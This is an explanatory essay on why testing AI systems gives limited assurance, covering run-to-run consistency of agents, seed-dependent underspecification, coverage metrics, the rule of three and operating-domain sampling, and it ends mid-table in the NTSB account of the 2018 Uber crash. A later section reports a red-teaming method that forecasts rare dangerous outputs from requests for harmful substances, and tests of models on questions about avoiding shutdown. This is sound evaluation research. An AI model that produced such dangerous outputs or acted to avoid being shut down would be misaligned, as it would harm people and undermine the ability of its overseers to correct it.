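From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points but consistency rose by only 0.034. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, is nearly as consistent as either, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of the tasks and scored 0.84 for consistency, which no other agent exceeded. With accuracy that low, it could not have scored below 0.55.

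Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. A model that fails a task every time also counts as consistent, which probably explains part of the result. The agents' choice of actions was more stable than the order of those actions, and the time and money they spent varied widely, especially on the GAIA benchmark.

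The researchers combined consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its results) into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, the score improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably. But on GAIA, agents got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. A shop could then trust an agent's average confidence more but still not know which refunds to check.

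The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. It also mixes different causes of variation. It used a temperature of 0 where possible, but the reasoning models did not support that setting, and web pages can change between runs on GAIA.

In *New Paper*, a blog post on the earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, reliability would be perfect in three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that consistency would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough, but they put that level at 99.9% or more for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

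### Repeated runs and error bars

A tester can replace a single pass-or-fail verdict with an estimated success rate and a margin of error. If an agent succeeds in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 90 successes in 100 runs, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The shop can then set a requirement such as "at least 80% of runs succeed" and accept the agent only if the whole interval lies above 80%.

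Comparing two versions takes more runs. Suppose an update lowers the success rate from 90% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop needs about 200 runs of each version. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs before an experiment, and reporting pass@k and pass^k as well as the average. Failures that occur once in thousands of runs require far more testing.

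More tasks cannot fully make up for too few runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. When each configuration has run only once, a statistical test can show that the two recorded runs differ by more than chance differences between tasks would explain, but not that one configuration is generally better.

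The test runs also have to cover the conditions in which the system will be used. Yuan and colleagues advise testers to sample at a temperature above 0, repeat the runs and report error bars, or to use 32-bit arithmetic if they can do only one run at temperature 0. They found that even averages over many runs can change with the hardware. A hundred runs on one lightly loaded server may therefore produce an average that has a small margin of error but is wrong for a busy one.

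### Sensitivity to rewording

A customer who writes "my parcel hasn't turned up" should get the same treatment as one who writes "my parcel is late". A test that checks this is called an invariance test. The evidence on how often models fail such tests is mixed. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, and found that the accuracy of two small models fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but more changed from right to wrong.

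Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that models often appear sensitive to a prompt's wording because of how their answers are graded. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and traced much of the variation to rigid scoring methods, which often reject correct answers that are phrased differently. They conclude that modern models handle rewording better than researchers had believed.

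*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 decision problems, ran each new version four times and found no reliable change in how often four models prioritised the subject in need of protection. The experiment excluded any rewording that either of two checking models rejected, and the paper does not extend its conclusion to rewording in general.

Model graders can also be sensitive to rewording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave grading models several versions of the same instructions and found that the verdicts often differed between versions. Human annotators gave the versions an average equivalence rating of 76 out of 100, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in meaning.

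In Rabanser and colleagues' study, most of the strongest models lost little accuracy on tau-bench when the instructions changed, but on GAIA agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. The researchers suggest that tau-bench's customer service tasks leave few sensible courses of action, while slightly misreading one of GAIA's research questions can send an agent on a different search. Faults injected into the tools caused less trouble, and 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA.

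A tester who runs each wording once cannot tell this effect from ordinary variation between runs. The refund agent, with its 90% success rate, might pass on one wording and fail on another even if the wording made no difference. Only repeated runs of both wordings can show whether the difference is real.

### Flaky tests and engineered determinism

Conventional software has unreliable tests too. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code, perhaps because it relies on a slow network. Thinking Machines Lab describes a parallel program that involves no learning but can give a different total each time it adds the same 100 numbers on 100 cores, depending on which core finishes first.

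Programmers can usually remove such variation as a defect or allow for it. A test of the parallel program might accept any total within a millionth of the expected one, because a small rounding error normally causes only a small error in the total. A tolerance also works for the damage checker on most photographs, since it makes no practical difference whether the estimated chance of damage is 0.73 or 0.7300001. It doesn't work for generated text, because a tiny change in probability can replace one word with another and turn "refund approved" into "refund denied".

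A stronger objection is that engineers can make learning systems deterministic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility of large models "a tractable engineering problem", and the batch-invariant software supports that view. The paper also describes LLM-42, a system that enforces determinism only for the requests that need it, so its overhead grows roughly with their share of the traffic. For a single model's answer, the second assumption therefore fails mainly because repeatability is expensive and slows the system. But a shop that rents a model over the internet depends on its supplier to accept that expense and slowdown. Even with a deterministic model, results can still vary because web pages change and customers give an agent different replies.

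Repeatability still lets a developer reproduce a failure and check whether a change has fixed it, but it does not make a system predictable. Suppose the shop makes its refund agent fully deterministic. The request that used to succeed on 90% of runs will now always succeed or always fail. If it succeeds, the tester will see a perfect record after five runs or 5,000, but will have learned the result for only one exact wording. A customer who phrases the request differently sends a new input, and the agent may fail on it every time.

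Testers of a deterministic system therefore gain nothing by repeating an input and have to vary it. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical measures of how much an agent's answers and steps change when an input's wording changes but its meaning does not. These measures cover only the variations that testers think to try.

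## Models that pass the same test and behave differently in use

Suppose the shop trains its damage checker ten times on the same 9,000 photographs, and every copy scores about 96% on the held-out test. The copies differ only in their training seed, which determines the random starting weights and the order of the photographs during training. The shop could reasonably pick any of them. But if customers photograph mugs on white tablecloths, and the 10,000 labelled photographs include almost none of these, one copy may judge them well and another badly. The shop can't tell from the held-out scores which copy will do better on these photographs.

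The third assumption is that results on tested cases also hold for untested ones. For a learning system, this usually means expecting that if it scores well on average on held-out data, it will perform as well on the data it receives in use.

### One equation with two unknowns

The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, including x = 6, y = 4 and x = 9, y = 1. Any of them works for someone who needs only the sum, but someone who needs x also needs a second equation, such as x − y = 2, which leaves only x = 6, y = 4.

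D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, applied this idea to training. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models with about the same error on held-out data. They write F* for the set of these near-equivalent models. In symbols,

F* = {f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

where R(f) is a model's average loss on data from the training source, R_min is the lowest loss available and ε is a small margin. A held-out test can show that a model belongs to F*, but it cannot show which member the shop has got. This matters only if the members behave differently in use.

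Their simplest demonstration is an epidemic forecast with no neural network. The standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. If S people out of N are still susceptible and I are infected, the number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early data reveal that difference and nothing else about the two unknowns. The following pairs of values fit the same early case counts in a population of a million:

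| β | D | Early growth per day | Most people infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 days | 0.1 | about 153,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 day | 0.1 | about 4,300 |

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this model, so errors in the forecast could not have come from using the wrong model. The forecast still depended on an arbitrary choice, the value of D at which the fitting program started. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by separately measuring how long patients stay infectious, which in effect adds a second equation.

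### Retraining a model to see what changes

For larger models nobody can write down F*, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it.

1. They trained the same model several times on the same data and changed only something arbitrary, usually the seed.

2. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores.

3. They ran every copy on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one required behaviour instead of average performance.

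4. They checked whether the copies differed more on the stress tests than on the held-out test, whether the held-out scores predicted the differences, and whether chance could explain them.

Some stress tests use shifted data, which differ from the training data in a known way. For the damage checker, the shop could photograph 200 returned mugs on white cloth. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model called BiT, which means that they took one model already trained on another collection and trained it further on ImageNet. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

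| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted images. Accuracy varied less on photographs of objects in unusual settings, but the copies often disagreed about individual photographs. Two BiT copies gave different answers for 25% of the unusual photographs, compared with 6% of the ordinary ones.

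The same thing happened when the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' ability to separate diseased from healthy eyes varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Small samples vary more, and there were only 287 test images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. But a statistical test that allowed for this gave a 0.7% probability of so large a difference arising by chance. Two copies whose risk estimates were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types differed clearly on the new one, so a clinic that bought the new camera could not tell from the earlier results which kind of copy it had.

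A subgroup test splits an existing test set and scores each part separately. The shop might compare white mugs with dark ones. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, grouping the cases by skin type on a standard scale. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall. But some groups were small, and only one of the four skin types they checked, with 798 cases, showed a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). They call this result exploratory, and it is weaker evidence than the retina result.

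A matched-pair test checks a metamorphic relation by changing one thing about an input and comparing the two outputs. Researchers took a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, shifted the time of day in each record, and also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Neither change should matter much if the model relies on the patient's physiology instead of the hospital's routine. Two copies of the model that differed only in their random seeds both changed many of their decisions, but one was far more sensitive, and the changed decisions were mostly in different cases.

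Matched pairs of sentences can also expose stereotypes. Researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 copies did about equally well on the ordinary test, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's ratings. Each copy then rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Copies with weak associations could score as well on the ordinary test as those with strong ones, so the task did not require the stereotype.

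### Do the copies fail alike?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. The white tablecloths are an example, and a shift can also build up after release. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that happens to predict the label in the training data. If staff photographed most of the damaged mugs on the returns desk, the checker might learn to recognise the desk. Underspecification means that the training process does not determine which of several rules the model learns. All three can contribute to one failure. For example, a model that has learned to recognise the desk does well until customers send photographs from home.

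Shortcuts do not always come from underspecification. Doctors often mark the skin beside a suspicious lesion with a surgical pen. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on this ink, and *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* notes an earlier finding that a network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were markings beside them. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model on such data has to use it. Every well-trained copy should therefore learn the same shortcut and fail in the same way on unmarked skin. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and they distinguish it from underspecification by checking whether identically trained models fail in the same way.

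The remedies also differ. Making a model ignore the ink would lower its held-out score, because the ink helps on that data. If the training process is underspecified, another model may behave properly and score just as well. In a preliminary experiment with the kidney model, the researchers removed the time of day from the training data, and held-out performance did not drop.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could classify every training and held-out picture correctly from the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or the position. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.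 They point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

If the simple network learns the position with every seed, all its copies will fail in the same way, even though the data would have allowed it to learn the shape. Agreement between copies therefore shows that the whole set-up favours one rule, not that the data require it. D'Amour and colleagues accept that changing only the seed underestimates the problem, because engineers also choose the network's design, the size of each training step and much else for convenience.

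### How much of the difference is noise?

Two copies can get different held-out scores without differing in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers to find out how often this happens. For a task with two possible answers, Jordan derived an approximate formula for how much the scores of equally good copies vary:

variance ≈ error rate / 2n

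where n is the number of test items. The damage checker has an error rate of 4% on 1,000 photographs, so the standard deviation is √(0.04/2,000), or about 0.45 percentage points. A copy that scores 96.4% may be no better than one that scores 95.6%.

Jordan split the test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, into two halves. Among 60,000 fully trained copies of a model, the quarter that scored best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Training repeatedly and keeping the copy with the highest score would have gained almost nothing.

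Jordan trained 1,000 copies of another ImageNet classifier and estimated how much their true accuracy varied after removing the noise. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. This independently supports the 2020 finding that copies can be nearly equal on familiar data and differ on shifted data. But the differences in average accuracy on sketches were modest, since it takes about 50 copies to find two that are more than a point apart. The pixelated photographs caused a much larger spread, so a tester cannot assume that every shift will expose large differences between copies.

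### Language models since 2020

BERT and ResNet-50 are old models, and researchers have since repeated the exercise with newer language models. Most of these were small, because pretraining, the first stage of training, is also the most expensive. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, except in two runs where training had become unstable.

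The individual answers were much less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. With four options and chance agreement of 25%, that means two copies choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Small models guess a lot, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Still, someone who replaced one copy with another would see almost the same score but many different answers. Fine-tuning can also have this effect, as *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found on standard language tests.

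Sometimes the test scores differ too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly among models with 1.3 billion weights trained from eight seeds, while their ability to predict text stayed fairly stable. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) showed that scores on some tasks form two clusters, so one seed produces a model that can do the task and another produces a model that cannot. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the chance of getting a capable model rises with model size.

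*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), a study of 278 small models, is the closest successor to the 2020 experiments. The models learned about 5,175 cities from statements such as the distance between two of them, without being given the coordinates. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines drawn between cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The stress test mixed the two groups.

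The models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, and after fine-tuning the median model answered 89% of the ordinary test questions correctly. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Selecting models by low pretraining loss barely helped to find those 15, since the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of them.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. Giving a model the true coordinates raised its accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while giving it shuffled coordinates had no effect. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good one. Copying the good model's internal activity raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Copying its outputs left them at about 7%, even though their outputs then matched the good model's more closely than before. So two models can give very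 similar answers and still respond differently to further training. The city task is artificial, but Yang and Park got a similar benefit from copying internal activity in language models with 160 million and 410 million weights.

Evidence from a larger model is more reassuring. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion weights, on mathematics with three different seeds, and tested it on mathematics and other skills, including programming and following instructions. By the end of training, the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.6 percentage points on each of the eight tests scored as percentages. However, all three runs started from the same pretrained model, so they could not show differences that arise in pretraining. In Yang and Park's experiment, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed.

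Other fine-tuning projects have found larger differences. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually put in their error bars. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward signals for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts, with three training runs for each. With one signal, the measured effects on behaviour were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have shown either a positive or a negative effect.

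The 2020 finding therefore holds for language models with up to about a billion weights, at least for individual answers and some skills. There is little evidence about the largest models. The biggest set of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues list is ten copies of a model with 7 billion weights, which its developers have not released.

### Bigger models and more varied data

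More varied data should help, since a checker whose training set included thousands of white mugs on white cloth would be less likely to get them wrong. There is also some evidence that copies of a larger model become more alike as they train. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five copies of each PolyPythias model gave to the next token. Late in training, the copies' predictions moved closer together for the larger models but not for the smallest.

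The copies agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but less on nouns and verbs. On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. An ordinary test set can miss this disagreement because it contains few examples of anything rare.

BiT, an older model, is also a counterexample. It had learned from a very large image collection before fine-tuning and was much more accurate than ResNet-50, but its copies still differed on corrupted photographs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. A model that must recognise birds on city streets should attend to shape and ignore the background, while one that reads traffic signs may need to attend to colour. If several such rules fit the training data equally well, more data of the same sort will not show which is right. Pictures of birds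 on city streets would, so suitably varied data could still help.

Larger models may also come to share their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had built them. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this, since two models that both give the right answer would agree and both be marked wrong. But if the pattern is real, scale may replace failures that differ between models with failures they share. Users could then no longer find these failures by comparing models, or avoid them by changing supplier.

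### Failures that nobody imagined

A stress test can only check a requirement that someone has thought of. A tester who has never considered white tablecloths will not photograph mugs on them. Passing other stress tests is little evidence that a model would meet the missed requirement, because D'Amour and colleagues found that copies' results on one stress test were often only weakly related to their results on another. They recommend that developers design tests for each application instead of relying on standard benchmarks.

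Choosing the copy that does best on a stress test is also risky. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how well image classifiers trained with different seeds withstood small changes to their inputs, then repeated the test on a second set of images. The two results had a correlation of at least 96.6% for handwritten digits. For the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so a copy that looked robust on the first set could easily be ordinary on the second.

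Comparing copies can reveal some failures that nobody foresaw. The shop could run all ten damage checkers on customers' photographs and pick out the ones on which the checkers disagree. Staff would need to label only those photographs, and they might notice that many show white tablecloths. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies the related problem of finding the smallest stress test that decides between two models that fit the same data.

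Different random seeds may not produce different enough models, so Teney and colleagues add a penalty during training when the outputs of any two models respond to the same small changes in a picture. They trained three models to answer questions about photographs this way. The models gave the same answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Nobody had to name the competing cues beforehand, but someone still had to judge which model was using the right one, or supply data that could be used to determine it.

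Neither method can find a mistake that all the models share, such as one they learned from wrong labels.

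## What a finite set of tests can show

The third assumption is that testing enough cases will cover everything that matters. Testers can judge what is enough by measuring how much of the program the tests have run, or by counting how many tests have passed.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Nearly every line of the damage checker's code runs for any photograph, so code coverage cannot show which kinds of mug the tests have missed. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed measuring neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's internal units (neurons) that a set of tests activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output is above a chosen threshold.

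Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, at least distinguishes between sets of tests. *DeepXplore* reports that 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Later measures are finer. One defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) divides the range of each neuron's output during training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another checks whether the tests push a neuron's output outside that range.

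However, a network's answer depends on combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron in the damage checker responds to white mugs and another to white backgrounds. A white mug on a dark table activates the first, and a dark mug on a white tablecloth activates the second. Those two photographs give 100% coverage of the pair, but neither activates both neurons at once, as a white mug on a white tablecloth would. Even 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns of active and inactive neurons, too many for any tester to try.

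*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, which is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, accepts that coverage measures can point to systematic errors but argues that they cannot establish whether a system is good enough for its intended use, which a tester can determine only by counting failures.

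### The rule of three

Suppose the shop's chatbot passes 10,000 tests without a single failure. How often might it still fail? If it fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

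Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For a chatbot that receives 10 million requests a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day that the tests cannot rule out |
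|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

Passing 10,000 tests without a failure is not enough to distinguish a chatbot that never fails from one that fails 3,000 times a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day would require testing it on three days' worth of traffic.

One failure among the 10,000 tests raises the bound from 3 in 10,000 to about 4.7 in 10,000. If the developers correct the fault and the chatbot passes the same 10,000 tests, the bound does not return to 3 in 10,000, because they have fitted the chatbot to those tests. They need new tests, which must also be independent. A hundred questions in a hundred wordings each make 10,000 tests, but if the chatbot tends to get every version of a question right or every version wrong, they provide little more evidence than 100 tests would.

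By the same calculation, the three tests of the shipping fee provide almost no evidence that the program works. A program that failed on 63% of orders would still pass three random tests 5% of the time. The tests were convincing only because the tester knew how the program worked. Nobody understands the chatbot that well, so confidence in it has to depend almost entirely on the number of tests.

### Rare failures in cars and aircraft

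In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. The exact form of the rule of three gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

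That is the best case, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, with about 96 deaths over that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could provide useful evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock point out that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

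A large fleet can now cover such distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. But Waymo could collect these miles only after deciding that the cars were safe enough to drive without a human driver. The total is also not directly comparable with the 275 million miles, which must be driven without a death and are calculated from the death rate for all American roads. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

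Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. A contributor to a mailing list on system safety objected to this in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, because nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road. The contributor and colleagues instead calculated how much a record of driving could add to that confidence. If the earlier evidence makes it 90% likely that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and 10% likely that it is double the human rate, then 100 million miles without a death reduces the 10% to about 1.4%. The same driving justifies much less confidence in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but this result depends on the initial 90%, which engineers have to justify some other way. The contributor still finds the simpler calculation useful for exposing claims based on far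 too little evidence.

The problem is older than learning systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement like those for aircraft controls, that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once every 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

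The two NASA researchers also asked whether a record of successful repairs could shorten testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing takes less time when software acts rarely and runs quickly. If a system handles one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years, provided that someone can judge the answers that fast.

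Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". This limit applies to conventional software too, but it is a bigger problem for learning systems, because an engineer who cannot test a conventional program for a million years can at least read its rules and reason about what they allow.

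### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a failure was. Two chatbots might pass the same test even though one has no chance of giving a dangerous answer to the request and the other has a 1% chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet occurred in testing. Their method has five steps.

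1. The developers collect a sample of requests, for example 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous substance.

2. For each request, they estimate the probability p that the model gives the unwanted output. They can sample many answers to the same request, or calculate the probability of one particular answer from the model's token probabilities.

3. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.

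4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ.

5. They extend the line to a larger n, such as 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst of the 1,000 requests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the output, or 10⁻³, and the tenth worst has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent for the top 0.1% of requests is then three-quarters of the exponent for the top 1%. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by three-quarters again, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%.

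Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 chemical and biological substances and using small samples to predict the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst request were that accurate. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, were too low 72% of the time.

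Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the overall risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a dangerous answer.

The researchers also applied the method to ordinary use by giving a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions about matters such as avoiding being shut down. The average error in the predicted probability of the worst answer was 0.05. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

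A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is much better than none, but that margin is wide for a decision about release. A forecast of 30 failures a day could mean anywhere from three to 300. The line is based on only ten requests, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues could check was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests requires a millionfold one. Most importantly, they assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source.

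### Matching the tests to the conditions of use

Wiesbrock shows why that assumption matters with a program that tells dogs from cats, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Neither has made a mistake, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would see an accuracy of 90.7%.

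Wiesbrock proposes writing down the conditions in which a system will operate and assigning them probabilities. For a train that detects obstacles, the developers would list types of track, signals, weather and people near the line, and divide each into classes, such as strong, moderate or weak wind. They would estimate how common each class is and how the classes affect one another. For example, there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days. A computer draws test cases in those proportions. If the developers already have test results from a different mix, they can reweight them to match, as the two testers could have done with their cats and dogs. The classes should be fine enough that the system is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class.

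The model also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose the customer will accept a failure rate of at most 1% and the developers expect the true rate to be 0.5%. To keep the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one at 5% each, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 3,100 tests. If both failure rates were 10,000 times lower, it would require over 31 million, and he recommends combining the approach with simulation.

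An acceptable average can hide an unacceptable difference between groups. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system must miss no more than one in 100 million people on the tracks. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people were equally common, a system that missed one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people would roughly meet that requirement. The tester therefore has to set the requirement for each group and draw enough cases from each.

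Wiesbrock admits that dividing up the operating conditions systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is still better than none. A rough estimate of how many cats there are, for example, does little harm. Leaving out an operating condition is more serious, because the tester will never draw it as a test case and the calculated bound will look just as good as if the condition did not exist.

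### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

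| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

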